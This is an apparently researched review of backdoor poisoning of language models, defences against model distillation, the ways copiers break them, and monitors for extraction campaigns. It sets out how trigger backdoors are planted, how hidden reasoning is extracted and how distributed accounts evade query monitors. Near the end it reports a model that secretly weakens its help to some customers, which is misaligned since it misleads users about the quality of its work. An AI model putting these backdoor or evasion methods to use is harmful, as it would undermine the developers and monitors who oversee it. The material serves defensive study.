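In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models received more text. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, continued with a trigger phrase and ended with 400 to 900 random tokens. The poison was meant to create a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes the model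 write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

An attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity by 50. Perplexity is high when a text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but 100 documents were not enough for an attack to succeed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

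The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When the team trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only after a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

Clean data probably matters so little because it doesn't contain the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the rule "after this phrase, write gibberish". But a protector who wants to make a model generally worse at writing code has to counteract all the correct code in the training data, just as Nightshade's cat images have to counteract real images of dogs. Nightshade needed more poisoned images as the amount of clean data grew, and the 250-document result gives no reason to expect that a few hundred faulty programs would spoil a coding model.

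A hidden trigger is also a poor deterrent by itself. Customers who never type the phrase notice nothing, so the trainer loses no business. A protector could threaten to reveal the trigger, but that would be closer to sabotage or blackmail than to protecting published work. The trigger's effect might also fade. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive all the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

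### Does the poison have to work?

Shan and colleagues want to make unlicensed data risky enough that trainers respect opt-outs or pay for a licence. Suppose a licence costs L, filtering costs F, and enough poison gets through the filter with probability q to cause a loss D. A trainer who cares only about money will buy the licence if

L < F + q · D

Figures in the Nightshade paper allow a rough estimate of how much poisoned data could cost a model trainer. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours on graphics processors and cost $600,000, or $4 an hour. Assuming a detector can check 100 pictures a second, checking 600 million takes about 1,700 hours and costs $6,700, around 1% of the training cost. If there is then a 5% chance of having to repeat the whole training, the expected loss is $30,000. The total is about 0.006 cents per picture, so a licence would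 save money only if it cost less than that. A detector that checked only one picture a second would still cost just about a tenth of a cent per picture.

Preparing such a detector is also inexpensive, since generating 10,000 Nightshade examples at 94 seconds each takes about 260 hours of computing. The loss D could be much larger for a company whose customers see broken pictures before it notices the problem. But a large possible loss also gives the company more reason to filter, and it can return to an earlier model if the new one turns out badly.

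Shan and colleagues point out that if trainers detect Nightshade pictures and leave them out, the poison works as a "do-not-train" label, keeping the artist's work out of the model without damaging the model. The label works best for pictures that the trainer doesn't especially want. Someone assembling a general collection can easily discard one picture in a thousand, and may prefer that to cleaning it and risking leftover poison, but someone who wants a particular artist's work has a reason to clean it.

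Fear of poisoned data alone could deter trainers, as long as they cannot tell how much of it they have collected. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days, and the University of Cambridge puts the total for Glaze and Nightshade at almost nine million by June 2025. But downloads are a poor measure of how many poisoned pictures are online. Running a detector on a recent scrape would give a much better estimate, and a trainer who found very few poisoned pictures would have little reason to be deterred.

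Websites can also raise a trainer's costs without corrupting anything, by sending crawlers into AI-generated decoy pages. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025) predicts that crawlers will respond by hiding better and filtering more, and that decoys will then have to improve too. A decoy can be changed before the crawler's next visit, unlike a poisoned picture that a trainer has already saved.

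Poisoning data, like cloaking faces, gives the trainer the advantage of moving second. Souly and colleagues note that the poisoner has to choose the samples first, while the trainer can later inspect both the data and the finished model. A new, secret method would be harder to filter because the trainer would have no examples to learn from. But protecting millions of artists requires a tool that anyone can download, including trainers.

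## How can a language model's answers be made hard to learn from?

Unlike an artist, a company that sells a language model's answers can keep its protection tool on its own servers, change it from one answer to the next, and close the accounts of customers it suspects of copying. But customers pay for answers they can read and use, and someone who poses as a customer to collect training data gets the same answers.

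### Distillation and reasoning traces

*Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that Google researchers developed it in 2015 and that its use in academic research is widely accepted.

In the original form, the student copied the teacher's full list of probabilities. A trainer who buys answers from a language model usually sees only text. The trainer therefore collects questions q and answers y, and trains the student to predict each token of an answer from the ones before it:

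L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's token.

The most valuable part of an answer is often the *reasoning trace*, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. One problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, concerns Betty, who wants a wallet that costs $100. She has half the money, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need? The final answer, 5, gives a student model almost nothing to learn from. The trace shows that half of 100 is 50, twice 15 is 30, the total is 95 and Betty needs 5 more, and the student can reuse each kind of step on other problems. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) write in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* that tens of thousands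 of traces can be enough to give a student reasoning ability comparable to its teacher's.

### Why companies and governments want to stop it

In a joint advisory from September 2026 (AA26-251A), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say that the companies reached the models through resellers and shared subscriptions, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

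Some of the advisory's details look unreliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that period. The general accusation has more support, because the companies that sell these models have described similar campaigns. Anthropic found a single reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Just Security's summary of its disclosure. MiniMax's campaign alone involved over 13 million exchanges. DeepSeek also used Claude to score answers during training, and altering Claude's reasoning traces would do little to prevent that. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in early July 2026 and manipulated OpenAI's models into repeating reasoning that the company keeps hidden.

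The companies stand to lose business to cheaper copies, and they also argue that copying is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that a student can acquire a teacher's abilities without its safety measures.

### Nasty teachers

Researchers tried to make classifiers hard to copy before language models wrote long traces. In *Undistillable* (2021), Ma, Chen and colleagues trained a "nasty teacher", an image classifier that still gave the right class the highest probability but spread the remaining probability very differently from a normal network. Its accuracy barely changed, but student models that copied its probabilities did much worse. Later students recovered much of the loss, for example by using the teacher's probabilities to train only their intermediate layers and the correct labels to train the final one. The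 method also offers little protection when the trainer sees only the teacher's chosen answer, because that answer is usually right, so a company that wants to protect a language model's text has to change the text itself.

### Antidistillation sampling

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes the probabilities to favour tokens that would harm a student model trained on the text.

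The protector's surrogate is a *proxy student* with parameters θ. Let ℓ be the proxy's loss on a fixed set of problems, such as a mathematics benchmark. If the proxy took one small training step of size η on a candidate token x, this loss would change by

Δ(x) = ℓ(θ + η · ∇log p(x; θ)) − ℓ(θ)

A positive Δ means learning the token makes the proxy worse at the problems. Computing Δ directly would take a separate training step and a full test on the problems for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes one token.

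Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. As η shrinks, Δ(x)/η approaches

⟨∇ℓ(θ), ∇log p(x; θ)⟩

This inner product measures how far the two gradients point in the same direction, and their order makes no difference. The protector can therefore reverse the question. Instead of measuring how learning the token would change the loss, it can measure how raising the loss changes the token's probability:

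Δ̂(x) = [log p(x; θ + ε∇ℓ(θ)) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

This is a *finite difference*, an estimate of a slope from two nearby points. The two points are the proxy and a copy that is slightly worse at the problems. If the worse copy assigns a token a higher probability than the proxy does, learning that token would push the proxy towards being worse.

The whole method has three steps:

1. Compute ∇ℓ(θ) once and save the worsened copy of the proxy. The experiments used ε = 0.0001.
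2. For each new token, run both versions of the proxy on the text so far. This gives Δ̂ for every candidate at once.
3. Draw the teacher's next token with probability proportional to

exp( log p_T(x)/τ + λ · Δ̂(x) )

Here p_T is the teacher's own probability and τ is the *temperature*. A higher temperature makes the choice more random. The parameter λ sets the strength of the protection, and with λ = 0 the teacher generates text as usual.

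### One token choice

Suppose the teacher is about to start a sentence in its solution to Betty's problem and has only three candidates. The temperature is 1, and the numbers are invented.

| Token | Proxy | Worsened proxy | Δ̂ | Teacher, λ = 0 | Teacher, λ = 0.003 | Teacher, λ = 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 60.0% | 58.5% | −253 | 70% | 29% | 6% |
| "Hmm" | 30.0% | 30.9% | 296 | 28% | 61% | 67% |
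| "fiber" | 10.0% | 10.6% | 583 | 2% | 10% | 27% |

For "So", Δ̂ is ln(0.585/0.600) / 0.0001 ≈ −253. At λ = 0.003, the method multiplies the teacher's 70% by e^(−0.76) ≈ 0.47. It does the same calculation for the other two tokens, then rescales the three results to add up to 100%.

Starting with "Hmm" instead of "So" doesn't make the answer worse for the reader. But "fiber" makes no sense here, and its share rises from 2% to 27% as λ increases. The teacher also has to continue from whatever token it drew, so one bad choice can lead to more.

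Published samples show the same progression. At λ ≈ 0.0025 (82.0% teacher accuracy), the trace about Betty reads normally apart from a slip ("1000 minus 95") and an odd reference to "Stingy Betty". At λ ≈ 0.0036 (70.8% accuracy), a trace about a painter's sales repeats the word "fiber" and contains a refusal to help, followed by a correct solution. At λ ≈ 0.0065 (28.4% accuracy), most of a trace is nonsense in two languages.

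### The original trade-off

The experiments used a teacher with 7 billion parameters, and a Qwen proxy and a Llama student with 3 billion each. The teacher could keep 70% accuracy while producing traces that left the student worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature could also ruin the student, but only after the teacher's own accuracy had fallen to 20%. The protection therefore does more than add randomness, and it worked on a Llama student even though the proxy was a Qwen model.

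The protection still gives honest customers less accurate answers. The same teacher scored 88.9% on GSM8K without protection in later tests reported in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026). A setting that lowers its accuracy to about 70% on such problems therefore makes it wrong almost three times as often.

Running the two proxies also takes computing power. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that antidistillation sampling raised the time per batch of answers from 25.8 to 89.2 seconds and almost doubled peak memory. Their speed figures imply that the protected teacher also wrote about twice as many tokens, which accounts for part of the extra time and would raise the bill for customers who pay by the token.

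### Retraining the teacher

*DOGe* (2025), short for Defensive Output Generation, builds the protection into the teacher by retraining its last layer to keep answers correct while making its next-token probabilities differ as much as possible from a proxy student's. The proxy isn't needed once the teacher is in use. The paper reports that the teacher stayed about as accurate while students trained on its output did far worse, though Ding and colleagues note that all those students had fewer than 4 billion parameters.

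This makes the answers less clear to readers. One solution that Hartman and colleagues reproduce contains the phrase "savings account vertical straight line", and other traces change topic abruptly or repeat themselves in new words. Hartman and colleagues also argue that retraining a teacher on a few benchmarks could make it forget other skills. They give this as a reason for leaving DOGe out of their comparison, so they didn't measure how serious the problem is.

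### Rewriting the trace

Another option is to edit the teacher's output after it finishes, without changing the final answer. Ding and colleagues' method, PART, makes two changes that should hardly bother readers.

PART removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". Student models assign these words low probabilities, which produce large gradients, so self-talk has an outsized effect on training although it contains little information about the problem. PART also moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that support it. People are used to reading a theorem before its proof, but a student model that learns this order has to state a result before working it out.

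A small model rewrites the traces, which adds about 4% to the computing. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 46.88 after training on rewritten traces and 54.17 after training on the originals. More data did not make up for the rewriting. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 43.60 across four benchmarks after training on 114,000 rewritten traces, compared with 49.93 after training on 17,000 original traces from another collection.

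These losses would slow a trainer down, but the answers are still far from useless for training. The large student solved 89.65% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 92.65% when trained on the original traces.

In a survey of 31 people, most found the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals and clearly preferred them to summaries. But the survey did not cover whether readers could find mistakes. A "Wait" can show a reader where the model was uncertain, and PART removes that signal.

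### Deleting influential sentences

Hartman and colleagues aimed at a few sentences instead of the whole trace. Earlier research had found that some sentences, called *thought anchors*, strongly influence the rest of a trace and its answer. The method, TARS, finds them through *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text:

1. It selects the parts of the teacher's attention mechanism that concentrate on a few earlier sentences.
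2. It scores each sentence by how much attention it receives through those parts from sentences further on.
3. It deletes up to k sentences, starting with expressions of uncertainty, plans and self-checks. It always keeps the statement of the problem and the final answer.

The teacher's accuracy cannot fall, because the editing happens after the teacher has answered. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, its accuracy stayed at 54.7% for every k. In several tests, students did worse as k rose, but the method had no effect on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many subjects, and little effect on the smallest Llama student in mathematics.

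The same number of deletions does more damage for readers when the trace is shorter. An automatic judge rated the quality of the original MATH traces at 4.62 out of 5, compared with 4.05 after ten deletions and 2.56 after thirty. Ten deletions lowered the score of the shorter GSM8K traces from 4.89 to 3.12. Thirty deletions also raised perplexity on MATH to 2.75 times its normal level, although the paper presents the deletions as hard to detect. Perplexity stayed within 7% of normal under antidistillation sampling.

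### Learned adapters

Dao and colleagues' method, CALA, moves the work of antidistillation sampling into training. A small added network, the *adapter*, adjusts the teacher's *logits*, the raw scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities:

adjusted logits = original logits + δ · adapter output

The setting δ runs from 0 (no protection) to 1. To train the adapter, the protector changes a proxy student slightly so that it predicts the teacher's traces less well. The adapter then learns to move the teacher's probabilities towards those of the worsened proxy, mainly where the proxy's predictions are uncertain. Other terms in the loss keep the adapted teacher close to the original, and the balance between these two aims shifts whenever they conflict.

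When the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K was 79% to 80%, a student averaged 47.7% with CALA and 50.8% with antidistillation sampling. CALA gave only slightly more protection, but it took 31.5 seconds per batch instead of 89.2, used hardly any extra memory and produced more fluent text.

Fluent text can still contain bad reasoning. In a blind check of 50 traces from each method, 36 of CALA's and 31 of antidistillation sampling's were strictly valid, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than a quarter of CALA's traces at this setting were therefore flawed, which matters to a student learning mathematics or an engineer checking a calculation, even when the final answer is right.

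### What providers actually do

Providers mostly hide the reasoning trace. Ding and colleagues describe two common practices, showing no trace or showing a short summary. Summaries seem to make learning harder. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports OpenAI's finding that student models trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on summaries in coding and defensive security.

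Hiding a model's reasoning trace keeps others from learning from it only if they cannot extract it. In OpenAI's internal tests, extraction attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. The company now scans the instructions its models send to outside tools for hidden reasoning. If a customer edits an earlier message, the system also discards the reasoning that followed, so the customer cannot ask the model about it in a new context.

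O'Shei objects that customers pay for these tokens and need them. When a model works on a long task by itself, the trace is often where a person can first see that something has gone wrong. Hiding the trace removes this benefit entirely, while all the methods above are meant to keep some of it.

At least one provider has also prepared false material. Leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, contained fabricated tool definitions. A tool definition describes what an outside program does and how a model can call it. A student model trained on records containing fake definitions could learn to call tools that don't exist. Honest customers lose little as long as the provider's own model ignores the fakes. The code shows that Anthropic built this defence, but not whether it harmed any student model.

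The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends that companies go further and "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. This would spare most customers, but companies would have to identify distillers accurately. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 99% of distillers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest accounts. It would flag about ten honest accounts for each distiller, and those honest users would get worse answers without knowing why. Lossless anti-distillation sampling, a 2026 method that Hartman and colleagues describe, avoids singling anyone out. It links the random choices behind answers to similar questions from different accounts, so a trainer with thousands of accounts collects less varied answers, while a single customer notices no difference.

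Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. A 99% cut to a campaign of 13 million exchanges would still leave 130,000, more than the larger of the two datasets Ding and colleagues used to train their student models. Whether 130,000 exchanges are enough to train a model depends on how much of each trace they reveal.

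## Do altered answers stop a determined copier?

Altered answers hold back a careless copier more than a determined one. In tests on small models, trainers undid much of the damage by cleaning the answers, asking questions again or training the student further. In one experiment, however, the protection held even after further training.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues point out in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) that the developers of antidistillation sampling, DOGe and PART all tested their methods against much the same trainer. It sends each question once, trains a student to imitate the answers exactly as they arrive, and then stops.

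In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine simpler defences against this careless trainer. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open model standing in for a commercial one. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 answers to mathematics problems, programming tasks and general requests. The table shows the strongest version of each type of defence. The last column gives the teacher's own score with the defence on, which is what honest customers would notice.

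| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Another model rewords every answer | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| 30% of answers are deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Answers stop after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Final answer only, no reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

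Removing the reasoning was the only change that made a large difference, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that programming is hard to protect because a program already contains the logic of its solution.

Even the mathematics result is hard to interpret. Deleting the reasoning from a finished response shouldn't affect whether the final answer is correct, yet the teacher's score fell to 12.6%. The deletion probably removed or garbled many final answers too, so the student may have done badly because it trained on broken answers. The student was also already a capable model, and the main results don't include its scores before distillation. It may have had little left to learn from this teacher, in which case there was little learning for a defence to prevent.

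### Cleaning the answers and asking again

Whether a defence works depends on what the trainer can do. Libon and colleagues propose that every test should state three things:

- The *query budget* Q is the total number of questions the trainer can send.
- The *data budget* D is the number of different questions the trainer has.
- The *interface profile* P describes what the service lets a customer send and see, for example whether it reveals token probabilities or shortens reasoning traces.

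Anything the trainer does with the answers afterwards counts as free, because the provider has no control over it.

The team applied this scheme to antidistillation sampling, using the same models and 5,231 GSM8K problems as its developers. The original test had implicitly set Q = D = 5,231. The team focused on five protection strengths that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. With the original kind of trainer, when the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20%, the student's fell by about 40%. At the stronger settings, the student ended up worse than before distillation.

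Much of this damage came from text that a simple program can remove. Antidistillation sampling often leaves the teacher stuck in a loop. In one trace, the teacher correctly works out that a man spends 72 minutes a day on his dog, then fills line after line with "xD". Deleting such repetitions alone raised the student above its starting accuracy at all five strengths.

Adding a step in which GPT-4o mini marked meaningless tokens for deletion worked even better, and the student's accuracy then fell only about as much as the teacher's. Discarding traces with wrong final answers made little difference, and filtering out improbable words made the results worse.

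The trainer can also ask again when an answer is wrong. With the total fixed at 5,231 queries, this helped little, because each repeat used up a query that could have gone to a new problem. With twice as many queries as problems, the student at the three weakest settings did almost as well as students of an unprotected teacher whose accuracy the team had lowered to the same level by raising its temperature.

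Extra queries may look like an unfair advantage for the trainer, but the protection makes honest customers ask again too. Libon and colleagues therefore suggest a *matched-utility budget*:

Q = D × (average number of attempts a customer needs to get a correct answer)

If every attempt had a 70% chance of success, each problem would take 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 attempts on average, or about 7,500 queries in total. But some problems are much harder than others, which raises the average. With this budget, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger settings, although the team interpolated the recovery figures from other budgets instead of measuring them.

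All of this assumes that the trainer can tell which answers are wrong. GSM8K comes with an answer key, and programs can often check code, but a trainer who wants to copy a model's legal advice or writing style has no such check. An honest customer often can't check either, and may use the wrong answer.

Some services let a customer supply the beginning of the model's answer. Supplying a single ordinary word raised the student's accuracy by about five more points, and with more queries, accuracy almost fully recovered at all five strengths. Antidistillation sampling changes the teacher's choice most easily where the teacher gives several continuations similar probabilities, and a fixed first word concentrates the probability on fewer of them. Providers can prevent this by removing the feature. Anthropic removed it from its models starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek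 still offers it.

### Giving more weight to useful traces

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, kept the number of queries fixed and did no cleaning. Their student decides which traces to learn from most. For an answer y to a question x, it estimates how much a small training step on that answer would lower its loss L on a separate set of problems:

v(x, y) = −⟨∇L(θ), ∇log p(y | x; θ)⟩

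This is the quantity that antidistillation sampling uses to find harmful tokens, with the sign reversed. Each trace in a batch then gets a weight proportional to

exp(η · v(x, y))

where η sets how selective the student is. If η · v is higher by 2 for one trace than for another, the first counts e² ≈ 7.4 times as much. A trace about a spaceship that breaks down into "raiding raiding raiding" gets very little weight, while one that works through a driver's yearly mileage step by step gets a lot.

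The team also proposed a cheaper defence, called *Product-of-Experts*, which blends the teacher's next-token probabilities p_T with those of a weaker proxy student, p_S:

p(next token) ∝ p_T^(1 − γ) · p_S^γ

Suppose there are two candidate tokens, and the teacher gives the first an 80% chance while the proxy gives it 20%. With γ = 0.65, the first token's chance falls to about 40%. The teacher loses some of its advantage over the proxy, but mostly avoids tokens that either model rates as very unlikely.

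The table compares the two defences on GSM8K, at settings that leave the teacher about equally accurate.

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student, equal weights | Student, weighted by value | Time to write answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |

With antidistillation sampling, the teacher loses 5 points of accuracy and a student that weights every trace equally loses 23. If the student weights traces by value instead, both lose about 5. On MATH, a harder benchmark, weighting raised the student's accuracy from about 9% to 13% under either defence, compared with 15% without one. Some protection therefore remains, but honest customers lose nearly as much accuracy as the copier does.

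Weighting requires extra computation and a set of problems with known solutions, but no further contact with the provider. Allouah and colleagues regard their figures as a lower limit on what a trainer can recover, because the trainer could also clean the traces or ask more questions.

### Training further after distillation

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a serious copier would follow imitation with *reinforcement learning*. In this method, a model writes many answers to problems whose solutions a program can check, and training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

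Distillation and reinforcement learning work well together. Reinforcement learning needs the student to solve a problem at least occasionally, because it has only successes to reinforce. A student that solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts has a 1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. Distillation seems to help mainly by providing those first occasional successes. In all five models on which the Oxford-led team tried both, distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave higher average accuracy than either alone.

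The team then applied antidistillation sampling at three levels, which reduced the teacher's performance by an average of 10%, 30% and 86% across three mathematics benchmarks. The student was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters.

| Traces the student learned from | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None (no distillation) | 24.3% | 40.3% |
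| Unprotected | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| Low protection (teacher down 10%) | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| Mild protection (teacher down 30%) | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| High protection (teacher down 86%) | 13.1% | 34.3% |

Reinforcement learning removed the effect of the low and mild levels of perturbation. At the high level, a gap of about six points remained, but the teacher model had lost 86% of its performance, so no customer would pay for it.

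As the first row shows, reinforcement learning alone took the student to 40.3%, so even unprotected traces added only 0.3 points in the end. The experiment shows that the damage from altered traces can wear off, but it is weak evidence that those traces pass on the teacher's ability. The best sign that they do comes from Minerva, one of the three benchmarks, where students of the unprotected, low and mild teachers all reached about 39%, compared with 36.9% for reinforcement learning alone.

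When the team repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, unprotected traces helped more, and the protection still worked after reinforcement learning. The student then scored 27.9% with unprotected traces, 24.3% with no distillation, 22.3% with low protection and 21.4% with mild protection, so a trainer would have done better to ignore the protected answers. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that this student may have had a worse teacher, and they doubt that any provider would accept a 10% loss of performance. Weaker settings did not noticeably harm the student even before reinforcement learning. Still, the results support the word "easily" in their title for only one of the two students.

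Computing limits kept the combined training to models with at most 3 billion parameters, and all the tests were in mathematics. Companies accused of distillation train far larger models, and it is unknown whether the damage wears off at that scale. It is realistic to assume that a copier would combine distillation with reinforcement learning, because developers of large models do so (DeepSeek went through three rounds of both). Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer, which is harder for essays or advice than for mathematics.

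The same study tested the defence that providers use most, showing a summary in place of the full reasoning trace. On the two harder benchmarks, students trained using summaries and final answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini did about as well after reinforcement learning as students trained using the full traces. In a similar test with open models, the student that relied on summaries was behind before reinforcement learning, and a small gap reappeared after a second round of training.

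This may be compatible with OpenAI's finding that exact traces teach better than summaries, which concerned coding and defensive security rather than mathematics.

### Does a useful answer have to teach?

Javaheri and colleagues conclude from their results that, generally, an answer informative enough for an honest user is also informative enough for a student model. For example, leaving steps out of a proof would hinder a copier, but it would hinder a researcher who asked for the proof just as much. Jiang makes a similar argument about rewording, and presents it as an observation from experiments rather than a proof that no defence can work.

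The argument is convincing for defences that add noise, because a cleaning model can usually delete whatever a reader would skip, such as a page of "xD". It is also convincing for proofs and programs, where the customer is paying for the method itself.

Hiding the steps in an answer does little harm to a customer who only wants the result, though it does harm one who wants to check the work. Someone who asks how much more money Betty needs for her wallet can use the answer "5", which teaches a student model almost nothing. Protection can also harm the student more than the teacher. In the Llama experiment, low protection reduced the teacher's performance by a tenth and the student's final score by a fifth.

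The argument also leaves out quantity. A customer needs one good answer at a time, but a student model needs thousands. Even if every answer is equally useful to both, a provider can still try to stop anyone from collecting that many.

### Watching accounts instead of answers

A *batch-level defence* looks for signs of copying across many queries. It could also catch a trainer who uses a model to grade another model's answers. Copiers make detection harder by spreading their queries over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

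The MiniMax campaign continued after Anthropic caught it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic has since built classifiers to detect suspicious patterns, shares technical indicators with other laboratories and checks educational and start-up accounts more strictly.

Providers usually try to link accounts through payment details, network addresses and devices. If a copier hides those links, only the questions remain. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a batch of incoming questions with a batch of ordinary ones. If a share ρ of the batch comes from a copier, the questions follow the mixture

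(1 − ρ) · P_b + ρ · P_a

where P_b describes ordinary questions and P_a the copier's. As ρ shrinks, the batch looks more and more like normal traffic.

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested this kind of monitoring on real chat logs with simulated campaigns added. Each campaign used 50 accounts, none busier than an ordinary user's. The monitor looked for groups of accounts whose questions shifted together more than those of any group of ordinary users in earlier weeks. Khilar fixed the design before running it on 17 weeks of data not used to develop it.

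Detectors caught campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks when the campaigns took their questions from a standard mathematics dataset, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost no campaigns. When the campaigns mixed in ordinary questions, the best detector caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the test.

Evading detection also made the copied data less useful. A detectable campaign of 3,000 questions raised the GSM8K score of a student model with 360 million parameters by 10.4 points, while the best campaign that no detector caught raised it by 4.4. The exact ratio between these gains is uncertain because they come from only one student model and 400 test problems.

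The test conditions favored the provider because the copier's accounts made up 14% to 50% of those under observation. Khilar found no usable detector at shares of 2.5% or below, and fifty accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%. Campaigns could also distort the monitor's record of normal traffic, which sharply reduced detection.

Honest customers can look like copiers too. A team running a standard benchmark from ten accounts set off the main detectors in 87% to 100% of weeks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every common distillation technique also has harmless uses.

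The hardest case is a *relay*, a reseller that passes on real customers' requests and keeps the answers. Khilar cites one from Anthropic's reports that forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. If the questions come from real users, the provider may not be able to detect the copying from their content. At the other extreme, a campaign of more than 151 million exchanges used only about 3,500 accounts, and Anthropic could link the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt.

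Monitoring the questions accounts send probably works best alongside other evidence. When Khilar gave the system 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of them all, but the test assumed the provider knew the campaign's size. A provider could also slow down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and see whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time.

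The best figures from a real service come from the company that runs it. Anthropic reported that its safeguards cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted by 90% to 99%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). A company can only count extraction it notices, and the figure doesn't measure how good the resulting student models were.

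The defense also harms some honest customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false positive rate below 0.1%, but adds that customers may have to pay for requests that the system wrongly blocks. If errors were spread evenly, a business sending 100,000 requests a day could have up to 100 of them wrongly blocked.

### Restricting particular subjects

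A provider can also refuse to answer in areas where copying would be especially dangerous. Anthropic prevents Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions, and Javaheri and colleagues cite a report that this foiled a rival developer's attempt to improve its own model's cyber skills. They consider the trade-off sensible in such a field. Refusing would make little sense for mathematics or ordinary programming, which are among the main things customers pay for. Blocking one model also leaves others open to copying. Anthropic says that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models.

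In June 2026, Anthropic announced a less visible restriction on using Fable 5 to develop competing models. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the company says it will make the model's help less effective without telling the customer, for example by modifying the prompt. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Secrecy makes it harder for a copier to notice the altered answers and clean or discard them, but an honest developer whose work triggers the restriction also can't tell why the answers got worse.

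## Do watermarks prevent distillation or only reveal it?

Watermarks don't prevent distillation. A student model can learn a teacher's skills from watermarked answers, but it also picks up a faint statistical pattern that the teacher's owner can test for. The test can give very strong evidence when the owner has the student's parameters, but it is much less reliable when the owner can only send the student questions. Whoever trains the student can also weaken the pattern in several ways, sometimes unintentionally.

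### Counting favoured tokens

Many text watermarks follow the design that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model writes each token, the provider's software takes three steps:

1. It combines the preceding token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a favoured list and the rest.
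3. It adds a fixed amount δ to the logit of every favoured token, then draws the next token as usual.

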